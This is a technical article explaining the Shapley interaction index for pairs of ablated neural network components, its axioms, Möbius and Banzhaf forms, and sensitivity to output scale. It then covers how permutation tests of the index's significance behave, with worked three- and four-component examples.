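# The Shapley interaction index for pairs of neural network components, and permutation tests of its significance

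## Components as players: ablation, coalitions and the Shapley value

The Shapley interaction index measures how much the joint effect of two players in a group differs from the sum of their separate effects. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Researchers apply it to neural networks by switching off parts in many combinations, recording the network's performance each time, and calculating whether the effect of one part depends on the presence of another. Because measurements are noisy, the index is rarely exactly zero, even for two unrelated parts. A permutation test helps to judge whether a nonzero value reflects more than noise. It shuffles the data many times, recalculates the index after each shuffle, and compares the real value with the shuffled ones.

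### What single removals miss

Removing parts of a network one at a time to see what breaks is the obvious way to find out what they do, but it can miss parts that matter. Suppose two parts, A and B, do the same job, and either one is enough. Removing only A changes nothing, because B still does the job, and removing only B changes nothing either. Removing both eliminates the behaviour, but an investigator who only tests the parts separately will conclude that neither matters.

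Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup that does nothing until the main component fails can match a useless component on every measurement taken one part at a time in the intact network, including the effect of removing it. Removing the main component first is the only way to tell the two apart. They also give an example from the language model GPT-2 small, where removing three main components together with their backups does 1.9 times the summed damage of the separate removals.

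In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found the same problem in a network small enough to take apart exhaustively. They evolved the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then lesioned it, meaning they removed parts of it. Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score, but the most damaging connection to cut was the loop from neuron 0 back to itself. This seems odd, because removing the neuron also removes the loop. When they lesioned many combinations of neurons and averaged the results, neuron 0 turned out to be the most influential neuron in the network.

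In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative sub-networks, or "experts", in each of its 32 layers. When they removed one particular expert from the first layer, average accuracy fell by 16% from 87.8%. Removing all seven others in that layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, though experts that did nothing on these tasks would give the same result.

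### Components and ways of switching them off

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off separately. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP"), which processes each position on its own and contains thousands of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models of roughly two to four billion parameters, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, or between 229,376 and 350,208 components when counted as neurons. Removing the heads and blocks most important for one task hurt other tasks about as much as that task, whereas removing a task's most important neurons hurt mainly that task.

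Ablating a component means switching it off. Later parts of the network use its output as input, so the researcher has to replace that output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different input.

These replacements remove different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer built by hand to report what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change, but zero ablation destroys it and the network fails. Whether the connection matters therefore depends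 on which ablation is used.

Ablation can also lower performance by giving later parts of the network false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this spoofing, as when the replacement value makes one input look like another, and distinguishes it from deletion, where the network loses information it needed. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson searched for the constant that hurts performance least. For the median component on a task in GPT-2 small, this constant caused 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under the mean. They interpret this to mean that the usual methods mostly measure spoofing. The best constant depends on what else the researcher has removed, and Li and Janson call a new search for every candidate set intractable. An analysis that needs hundreds or thousands of combinations will usually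 have to use a cruder replacement.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the familiar ablation methods on one scale. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, and examines components whose activity separates the two. A dose of +1 leaves such a component at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. Zero and mean ablation land at different points on this scale for different prompts, so two researchers who both report having "removed" a component may have removed different amounts of its signal. Some later components normally counteract the ablated one, but less so as the dose falls, so the network seems to repair itself and the ablation understates that component's effect.

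### Coalitions and the value function

Once the components and the ablation are fixed, the network defines a cooperative game whose players are the components. A coalition S is a set of components left intact while the researcher ablates the others under study. The value function v(S) is the network's measured output or performance when only S is intact. With n components there are 2ⁿ coalitions, from the empty set to the full set N.

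Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, set up such a game for image-recognition networks, with filters (the units that detect patterns in an image) as the players. They fixed each absent filter at its mean output, left all the weights unchanged, and measured the network's accuracy. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, put an on/off gate on each of the 144 attention heads in the language models BERT and RoBERTa and defined v(S) as the model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the three input channels of a single head (query, key and value) as players, which gives eight coalitions per head. An absent channel carries information from a contrasting prompt.

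The game depends as much on the output measure as on the ablation method. Suppose components A and B each add one unit to the network's score for the right answer, and nothing else adds anything. Measured by score, A and B are independent, because each adds one unit whether or not the other is present. If we measure accuracy on the same network instead, their interaction depends on the score needed for a correct answer. If one unit is enough, A and B are redundant, since either can produce the correct answer alone. If two units are needed, neither improves accuracy without the other.

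*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for removal-based explanations, treats a method as fully specified only when its description covers how it removes things, which behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, calculated exact values by measuring all 256 coalitions of a small transformer's eight heads, but notes that the results still depend on the players, the performance measure and the replacement. In one comparison he split the credit for performance on the training examples between the attention layers and the feed-forward layers. Attention received more credit, by 0.33 bits per example with mean replacement and by 0.48 with zeros. It also received more when he switched to accuracy and to an unclipped likelihood score, so in this comparison the choices affected the size of the gap but not its direction.

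A result obtained with one ablation method does not always hold under another. Miller and colleagues re-examined a set of GPT-2 small components that earlier researchers had credited with 87% of the model's performance on one task. Other reasonable ways of ablating the rest of the model gave figures above 100% or below 0%. A score for a component, or for a pair of them, applies only to a particular game, and readers need to know the ablation and the measure to interpret it.

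### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. For duplicate A this is 1 when B is absent and 0 when B is present. Removing one component from the intact network measures only the second value, which is why the single removals above had no effect.

Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s to average a player's marginal contributions over all the coalitions it could join. The Shapley value of component i is

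φ(i) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and s is the number of components in S. The weights look arbitrary but have a simple origin. Start with everything ablated and restore the components one by one, in random order. There are n! possible orders. The members of S can arrive before i in s! ways, and the remaining n − s − 1 components can follow in (n − s − 1)! ways. So w(S) is the probability that i finds exactly S in place when it arrives, and φ(i) is its average marginal contribution over all orderings.

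In any ordering, the marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one, so the Shapley values also add up to that difference. Two components that are interchangeable in every coalition get equal values, and a component that never changes performance gets zero. If two performance measures are added together, each component's Shapley value for the combined measure is the sum of its values for the two measures. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that has all four properties.

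Whichever duplicate comes first in an ordering contributes 1, and the other contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of ½, whereas single removal gave both zero. In larger games the two approaches usually partly agree. In Yang's eight-head game, the correlation between single-ablation scores and Shapley values was 0.84.

Few networks are small enough for an exact calculation of Shapley values. With 144 heads there are 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, so researchers average each component's contribution over a random sample of orderings. Ghorbani and Zou estimated values this way for the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%, while removing twenty at random had no effect on accuracy.

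The Shapley value does not show where a component's credit came from. The table scores the two-component example above in the three ways described there.

| | Score (share of maximum) | Accuracy, one unit needed | Accuracy, two units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v with A only | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| v with B only | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| v with both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss when A alone is removed | ½ | 0 | 1 |
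| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Independent parts, duplicates and partners can all get the same Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou support their method with the example of a network that does well when two neurons are both present or both absent, and worse when only one is present. If the network does equally well with both and with neither, adding either neuron first does the same harm, and adding the other undoes it. Each neuron's Shapley value is then exactly zero, the same as for a neuron with no effect. The formula includes the interaction in its average, but here the positive and negative contributions cancel.

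With more components, Shapley values also don't show which ones work together. If A works only with B, and C only with D, and each complete pair adds 1 to the total, then all four Shapley values are ½. They are still ½ if A needs C and B needs D instead. Identifying the pairs requires comparing a component's marginal contribution with and without a particular partner, which the interaction index does.

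### Null hypotheses and shuffles

A null hypothesis is the claim that the effect being tested for does not exist. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A permutation test obtains the p-value by rearranging the data. It relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations does not change their joint probability distribution.

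Say a researcher splits six prompts at random into two groups of three. She runs one group through the intact network, which scores 9, 8 and 5, and the other through the network with one component ablated, which scores 6, 3 and 2. The intact network's mean score is about 3.7 higher. If the ablation makes no difference, any three of the six scores were equally likely to be the intact ones. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six. Only two of them give a difference at least this large in favour of the intact network, the actual 9, 8 and 5 and the alternative 9, 8 and 6. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the customary threshold of 0.05.

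All labellings are equally likely under the null hypothesis, so the test is valid for samples of any size. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) explains for the two-group case that the chance of a p-value at or below any chosen threshold is then no greater than that threshold. The actual arrangement is one of the possible labellings, so p cannot be zero, and with six prompts it cannot fall below 0.05. With twenty prompts in each group there are about 138 billion labellings, so researchers use a random sample of them. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives the p-value for M random shuffles as (1 + the number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + M), so the lowest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001. These shuffles of data are unrelated to the orderings of components in the Shapley value, although mathematicians call both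 permutations.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats exchangeability as the null hypothesis of a permutation test. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the shuffled items were not interchangeable, which may have several causes. In the example above, the researcher assigned the prompts at random, so the ablation is the only systematic difference between the groups. If she had given the intact network the easier prompts, the same test could have produced a small p-value even if the component had no effect.

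## The index calculated for a network of three components

To find out whether two components interact, a researcher can measure what component i adds to a coalition S, then restore component j and measure again what i adds. Without j, the marginal contribution of i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With j it is v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}). The change from one to the other is the second difference of the pair:

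Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

S is the context, the coalition of other components that stay intact throughout. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so j affects i's contribution as much as i affects j's. A positive second difference means synergy, a negative one means redundancy, and zero means that the two contributions add up in that context. Game theorists usually require v(∅) to be zero. A fully ablated network seldom scores zero, but this doesn't matter, because a constant added to every value of v cancels out of the formula.

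Researchers who ablate components tend to think in terms of losses, which makes the sign of the interaction easy to get wrong. When all the other components are intact, the second difference equals the loss from removing i alone, plus the loss from removing j alone, minus the loss from removing both. It is negative for redundant components, such as the main components and their backups in GPT-2 small, because removing both causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses. It is positive for synergistic components, because removing either one already destroys what they achieve jointly, so removing both causes a smaller loss than that sum.

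### Second differences in the example

A network has three components, a, b and c. Its score is the sum of 2 points if a, b or both are intact, 1 point if c is intact, and 3 points if all three are intact.

| Intact components | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The pair a and b has two contexts, one with c ablated and one with c intact.

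- Without c: 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2
- With c: 6 − 3 − 3 + 1 = +1

Components a and b are duplicates when c is ablated, but when c is intact, the bonus outweighs the duplication and they complement each other. For the pair a and c, the contexts are b ablated and b intact.

- Without b: 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0
- With b: 6 − 2 − 3 + 2 = +3

Components a and b are interchangeable, so b and c have the same second differences as a and c.

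Ablating a and b from the intact network, first separately and then together, would show only how they interact when c is present. Removing a lowers the score by 3 points, removing b lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5. The researcher would correctly calculate a second difference of +1 for a and b, but would have no reason to suspect that they do the same job whenever c is missing.

### Averaging over contexts

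The Shapley interaction index combines a pair's second differences into one number:

I(i, j) = Σ w(S) × Δ(S), with w(S) = s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The sum runs over every context S that contains neither i nor j, and s is the number of components in S.

These weights come from random orderings, as the Shapley value's do, except that i and j are treated as one unit, so there are n − 1 units to order instead of n. The weight w(S) is the probability that the components that come before the pair are exactly those in S.

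Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens describe the same weights in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* as a draw in two stages. The first stage picks a context size from 0 to n − 2, with each size equally likely, and the second picks one of the contexts of that size at random. The index is the expected second difference over this draw. With four components, a pair has one empty context, two contexts of size one and one of size two, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

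With three components, each pair has two contexts, each with weight ½. The index for a and b is therefore ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −0.5. For a and c it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, as it is for b and c.

The Shapley values of the same network are less informative because they are equal for all three components. Component a adds 2 if it arrives first, 0 if only b arrives before it, 2 if only c does, and 3 if both do. These cases have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its Shapley value is 2. Component b also gets 2, and so does c, since the three values must add up to 6. The interaction index distinguishes c from the other two, because c has a positive index with both a and b, while a and b have a negative index with each other.

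The index is also more sensitive to errors than the Shapley value, because it uses four coalition values at a time instead of two. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) estimates coalition values with a simplified model of the network. It shows that if no estimate is off by more than ε, a Shapley value can be off by at most 2ε and a pair index by at most 4ε. In the example, errors of 0.125 in the coalition values could in the worst case change the index for a and b from −0.5 to 0.

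### Origins and axioms

In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal credit the pair index to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who defined it in 1972. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to sets of more than two players. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens proved which properties uniquely determine the index. They believed that nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before, so they evidently didn't know of Owen's definition.

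Their proof starts from the Shapley value for single players and adds four axioms, each of which narrows down the possible formulas.

- **Linearity.** If two performance measures are added together, their indices add too, and doubling a measure doubles its index. Any index with this property is a weighted sum of the coalition values.
- **Dummy.** A component that adds the same amount to every coalition has no interaction with any other component. This forces the coalition values to enter the sum in groups of four, with the signs of the second difference.
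- **Symmetry.** Renaming the components changes nothing, so a context's weight can depend only on its size.
- **Recursion.** The index of i and j equals the value of i when j is always present minus the value of i when j is always absent. This fixes the weights.

The index satisfies the recursion axiom in this example. With b always present, a adds 0 if it arrives before c and 3 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 1.5. With b always absent, a adds 2 in either order, so its Shapley value is 2. The difference is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, the same index as before.

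Grabisch and Roubens also give an equivalent definition in which i and j merge into a single player. The index is the Shapley value of the merged player, minus the value of i in the game without j, minus the value of j in the game without i. When a and b merge, they add 2 if they join before c and 5 if they join after it, so their value is 3.5. The values of a without b and of b without a are both 2, so the index is again 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5.

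Fujimoto and colleagues object that the recursion axiom is technical and "tailor-made" for the result. They replace it with a condition on partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present. Such a group behaves like one player, so the interaction among its members should equal the value that player would have. This condition and several more standard axioms lead to the same index.

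The axioms are a good reason to use these weights if one already uses Shapley values, but a weaker reason otherwise. Grabisch and Roubens also apply their recursion axiom to the Banzhaf value, a different value for single players, and get a different interaction index. Neither proof shows which set of weights to use for a trained network's ablated states.

### When contexts cancel

If the bonus for having all three components rises from 3 to 4, the intact network scores 7. The second difference for a and b is still −2 without c, but with c it is 7 − 3 − 3 + 1 = +2. The index is therefore ½ × (−2) + ½ × 2 = 0.

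Components a and b do not work independently. Restoring b lowers a's contribution from 2 to 0 when c is absent and raises it from 2 to 4 when c is present.

A pair is separable if its second difference is zero in every context. A separable pair has a zero index, since any weighted average of zeros is zero. A pair that is not separable can also have a zero index, because positive and negative second differences can cancel. They cannot cancel if all of the pair's second differences are known to be zero or positive (or all zero or negative). In that case, a zero index does mean that the pair is separable, because every context has a positive weight.

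Researchers in multicriteria decision making, where the players are the criteria for a choice, have often read a zero index as independence, a positive one as complementarity and a negative one as substitutability. Mayag and Bouyssou (2019) question this reading. The example shows one way it can fail, and even when the index is −0.5, the pair is synergistic in at least one context. Fujimoto and colleagues more carefully describe a positive or negative index as an interaction "on average".

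Reporting the second differences for each context alongside the index shows when they cancel. With three components, each pair has two second differences, such as −2 without c and +2 with it. With eight components, each pair has 64 contexts, which fit on a plot. In larger networks, a researcher can group the contexts by size and report the mean and spread of the second differences for each size. The index is the unweighted average of those means, so readers can see which sizes contribute to it, although second differences may still cancel within a size.

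Another option is to average the absolute values. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, does this for the inputs of a predictive model, measuring the interaction of each input with all the others against many background examples, some of which give positive results and some negative. In the version of the network with the larger bonus, the mean absolute second difference for a and b is 2, which correctly indicates that they interact. However, noise makes absolute values positive even for a separable pair, so a mean absolute value above zero is evidence of interaction only if it exceeds what noise alone would produce.

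Cancellation can also happen across inputs. In a medical-insurance model that Oh studied, the interaction between smoking and the customer's other characteristics changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. Averaging v over all customers before calculating the index would mix customers below and above that threshold. Because the index is linear in v, the result would equal the average of the customers' separate indices, so it is better to calculate those first and look at how they vary.

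Researchers also can't tell from a negative index why the joint effect falls short of the sum. Oh points out that an OR function and an AND function can have the same pair index. Suppose a function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the researcher replaces an absent input with 0 or 1 at random. For OR with both inputs at 1, the average output is ¾ with both absent and 1 in the other three cases, so the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. For AND with the first input at 1 and the second at 0, the average output is ¼ with both absent, ½ with only the first present, and 0 in the other two cases, so the second difference is 0 − ½ − 0 + ¼ = −¼. In the OR function each input makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND function the second input prevents the first from having an effect. In Oh's tests, these situations could never be distinguished by interaction values alone. Labels that also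 accounted for each input's effect on its own, and the effect of the remaining inputs without it, identified them about three quarters of the time. For a pair of components, researchers can provide equivalent information by publishing the four coalition values behind each second difference.

### The Möbius form

A second formula for the index shows where a pair's score comes from by splitting v into parts that belong to particular sets of components. The part that belongs to a set T is its Möbius coefficient m(T), also known as the Harsanyi dividend, which equals v(T) minus the sum of the coefficients of all proper subsets of T. The coefficients of all subsets of S therefore sum to v(S).

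In the original example, with a bonus of 3, the single components a, b and c have coefficients of 2, 2 and 1. The coefficient for a and b together is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which corrects for counting their shared job twice. The coefficient for a and c is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and the coefficient for b and c is also 0. These coefficients add up to 3, and the intact network scores 6, so the coefficient for all three together is 6 − 3 = 3, which equals the bonus.

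The index can be calculated from the coefficients because each of the four terms in the second difference is a sum of coefficients. The coefficient of a set that contains neither i nor j appears in all four terms, twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels. The coefficient of a set that contains exactly one of i and j appears once with each sign and also cancels. The second difference in context S is therefore the sum of m(T) over all sets T that consist of i, j and any members of S, so a pair is separable exactly when every set that contains both components has a coefficient of zero.

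What remains is to find how often each coefficient counts. If T has t members, m(T) enters the second difference only in contexts that contain the other t − 2. In the random ordering, with i and j tied together, this happens when the pair arrives after all of those others. The pair and the others make up t − 1 units, each equally likely to come last, so the probability is 1/(t − 1). Therefore

I(i, j) = Σ m(T) / (t − 1)

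where the sum runs over every set T that contains both i and j. Each joint effect counts in full for a set of two, by half for a set of three, by a third for a set of four, and so on.

This formula gives −2/1 + 3/2 = −0.5 for a and b, and 0/1 + 3/2 = 1.5 for a and c, as calculated earlier. With the larger bonus, the index for a and b is −2 + 4/2 = 0. Heidari and colleagues also use a matching formula for the Shapley value, which divides each coefficient by t instead of t − 1. The Shapley value of a is 2 − 2/2 + 3/3 = 2, as before.

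The index of 1.5 for a and c comes entirely from the three-way bonus, since these two components have no joint effect of their own. Other indices, such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, divide the effects of larger sets by different rules, but they also have to fit those effects into scores for smaller sets. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that Faith-Shap scores for sets of up to k inputs are fully reliable only if the model has no joint effects among more than k inputs.

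Möbius coefficients can also be used directly as an explanation. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, calculate them for a network's inputs instead of its components. In their example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards the meaning "calm down", an effect that disappears when any of the three is masked. They prove that the full set of coefficients reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ ways of masking n inputs. We learn little about the network from this identity alone, because it holds for any table of 2ⁿ numbers. Their experiments are more interesting, because they found that 10 to 100 coefficients were enough for a good approximation of most of the networks they tested.

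### Banzhaf weights

The Banzhaf interaction index uses the same second differences but gives every context the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻². This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other components to decide whether it stays intact. A coefficient m(T) then counts only if all t − 2 other members of T stay intact, so the Möbius form given by Grabisch and Roubens has 1/2ᵗ⁻² in place of 1/(t − 1).

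The Shapley and Banzhaf indices both include all of the joint effect of a set of two components and half that of a set of three. The two indices are therefore always equal in a network of three components, and both are −0.5 for a and b. The fractions first differ for sets of four, where the Shapley index includes a third of the joint effect and the Banzhaf index includes a quarter.

We can add a fourth component, d, which does nothing on its own, and give the network a bonus of 7 only when all four components are intact. The second difference for a and b is then −2 with neither c nor d, −2 with only c, −2 with only d, and −2 + 7 = +5 with both.

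| Context | neither | c | d | c, d | Index for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second difference | −2 | −2 | −2 | +5 | |
| Shapley weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +0.33 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.25 |

So a and b are synergistic by one index and redundant by the other, even though both indices use the same measurements. Neither index is wrong, because they average over different contexts. This is another reason to report the interaction in each context.

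The Banzhaf and Shapley indices can both be calculated from one expression. Suppose each component other than a and b stays intact independently with probability x. The expected second difference is then −2 + 7x², because the bonus matters only if c and d both stay intact. At x = ½ this is −0.25, the Banzhaf index. Its average over all x from 0 to 1 is +0.33, the Shapley index. Grabisch and colleagues prove that this method works for every game. The method relies on Owen's multilinear extension, which Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, describe as the expected value of v when each player joins independently with a given probability. Plotting the expected second difference against x would show that a and b are redundant in a heavily ablated network and synergistic in a nearly intact one.

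The choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf indices matters more in large networks. With 144 attention heads, a pair has 142 possible companions. The Banzhaf index weights contexts as if a fair coin decided whether each companion stays intact, so about 96% of its weight falls on contexts with between 59 and 83 intact heads. The Shapley index gives those sizes about 17% of the weight and spreads the rest evenly over the other sizes. If a network with half its heads ablated produces nonsense, most of its second differences there may be close to zero, and the Banzhaf index will mainly reflect the behavior of a broken model. The Shapley index gives more weight to contexts that resemble the normal network, but also to contexts in which almost all heads are ablated.

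Banzhaf weights also have a drawback for single components. In the three-component example, each component's Banzhaf value is 1.75, so the three values add up to 5.25 instead of the 6 points the network scores.

### The scale of the output

Adding a constant to v leaves the index unchanged, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies the index by the same constant. Other changes of scale can create an interaction or remove one. This is a practical problem for networks that choose among answers, because v can be either the probability p of an answer or its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), also known as the logit. Oh uses the probability of the predicted class, and Ren and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class.

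Suppose two components each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, whether or not the other is present. Their second difference in log-odds is then always zero, but their second difference in probability depends on the log-odds when both are absent.

| Log-odds with neither, one, both | Probability with neither, one, both | Second difference in log-odds | Second difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
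| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 |

The pair looks synergistic when the wrong answer is nearly certain at the start, because the probability rises slowly at first and then faster, but it looks redundant from even odds, because the probability is approaching its ceiling of 1. If a third component raised the log-odds from −4 to 0, the pair would be in the top row with that component ablated and in the bottom row with it intact. The pair is separable in log-odds, and its index in probabilities would also be zero, because the second differences of +0.28 and −0.28 would cancel.

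The second difference can also be zero in probability but not in log-odds. If the probability is 0.1 with neither component, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.5 with both, the second difference is zero in probability and −0.50 in log-odds.

Log-odds have no ceiling, so they don't produce redundancy merely because the network is already confident. This makes them better for studying how components combine inside the network. Probability is better for studying how often the model will give a certain answer, because that frequency has the same ceiling. The researcher should choose a scale before looking at the results and name it in any claim of synergy or redundancy.

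Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. In the three-component example, when c is absent, adding component a raises the score from 0 to 2 if b is absent and leaves it at 2 if b is present. Any such change of scale keeps a's contribution positive without b and zero with b, so a and b remain redundant in that context. Their synergy when c is present depends on the scale. The scores are then 1 with neither a nor b, 3 with either one alone and 6 with both, and taking the square root of every score changes the second difference from +1 to −0.01.

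## The basic permutation test: shuffling outcomes across coalitions

The simplest permutation test of the interaction index is the full shuffle, which can move any measured value to any coalition. No published study appears to report a permutation p-value of this index for a pair of network components, so the procedure below applies general permutation theory.

1. Measure v(S) for every coalition S.
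2. Calculate the index I(i, j) for the pair.
3. Shuffle the measured values among the coalitions, using each value once, and calculate the index again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are B shuffled indices.
5. Count the shuffled indices that are at least as far from zero as the real one, in either direction.
6. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Step 5 treats synergy and redundancy alike. A researcher who predicted the sign of the interaction before seeing the data can count only the shuffled values that are at least as extreme as the observed one in that direction. The shuffles need no new runs of the network, because they only rearrange recorded values.

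### The added ones

The more obvious formula is count / B, the share of shuffles that match or beat the real index. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this formula produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real index is equally likely to take any rank among all B + 1 indices, so the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. With 20 shuffles, count / B is at or below 0.05 when the count is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. With (count + 1) / (B + 1), the p-value is below 0.05 only when the count is 0, which happens 4.8% of the time.

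Adding 1 to both the count and B includes the real arrangement. Leaving it out matters most when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with 1,000 shuffles per gene. About 30 genes will have a count of 0, and count / B gives each of them a p-value of exactly 0, which remains significant after any correction for the number of tests. A network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs, so with 1,000 shuffles per pair, about ten pairs would get a p-value of 0 even if no pair interacted.

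With B shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Using few shuffles makes a real effect easier to miss, but it doesn't make false positives more likely.

Whether the formula is valid also depends on which shuffles the researcher allows. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that it is valid if the allowed shuffles form a group. This means that the set includes leaving the data unchanged, that each shuffle can be undone by one in the set, and that doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one in the set. The set of all shuffles meets these conditions. A researcher might instead allow only balanced shuffles, which swap exactly half of the values the index adds for values it subtracts, because these seem to represent "no interaction" best. But balanced shuffles don't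 form a group, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that they can lead to too many false positives.

### The result for the three-component network

In the three-component example, both contexts of a pair have a weight of ½, so the index is half the difference between two sums of four scores. For a and b, the first sum consists of the scores with nothing intact, with only a and b, with only c, and with all three, which is 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. The other four scores sum to 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the index is (9 − 10)/2 = −0.5. For a and c, the two sums are 11 and 8, so the index is 1.5.

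A shuffle changes the index only by changing which four of the eight values it adds and which four it subtracts. The 40,320 orderings of the eight values produce only 70 such splits, each 576 times, so a researcher can list all 70 instead of drawing shuffles at random. The p-value is the fraction of the 70 splits that give an index at least as extreme as the real one, counting the real split itself.

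| Distance of the index from zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of splits | 16 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| p-value | 70/70 = 1 | 54/70 = 0.77 | 36/70 = 0.51 | 20/70 = 0.29 | 6/70 = 0.09 |

The index of −0.5 for a and b has a p-value of 1. The eight values add up to 19, an odd number, so they can't be split into two groups with equal sums, and every split gives an index at least 0.5 away from zero. The indices for a and c and for b and c are both 1.5, with a p-value of 0.77. None of these interactions is significant by the usual standard, even though the function contains a duplicated job and a bonus for all three components together.

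No pair could have reached 0.05 with these eight values, because even the most extreme index has a p-value of 0.09. The p-value is this high partly because three coalitions score 2. Swapping one 2 for another doesn't change the index, so three splits tie at 4.5 and three at −4.5. Without ties, the most extreme index would have a p-value of 2/70, or 0.03. Hemerik and Goeman describe a correction that decides borderline cases at random. Here, an index of 4.5 would count as significant with probability 0.58, which brings the overall false-positive rate to exactly 5%. However, two researchers with the same data could then reach opposite conclusions.

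Larger networks don't have this shortage of arrangements. With four components there are 16 coalitions, and the Shapley index gives them four different weights (plus or minus 1/3 and plus or minus 1/6), with four coalitions at each weight. There are about 63 million ways to assign the 16 values to these weights. The more serious problem with the full shuffle is its null hypothesis, which adding components does not fix.

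### Why the full shuffle misses these interactions

The full shuffle assumes that the values are exchangeable among coalitions, which means that no component has any effect, alone or together with others. This is a much stronger assumption than that a and b do not interact. It is false for any network that performs better intact than fully ablated, and researchers usually know it is false before they run the test.

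A component's separate effect cancels out of every second difference, and therefore out of the real index, but it still affects the spread of the shuffled indices. With three components, the standard deviation of the shuffled indices is √2 times the standard deviation of the eight values. In the example this is √2 × 1.77 = 2.5, so an index of 1.5 is unremarkable. If c contributed 10 points on its own instead of 1, all the real indices would stay the same, but the standard deviation of the shuffled indices would rise to 8.4 and the p-value for a and c would rise from 0.77 to 0.91.

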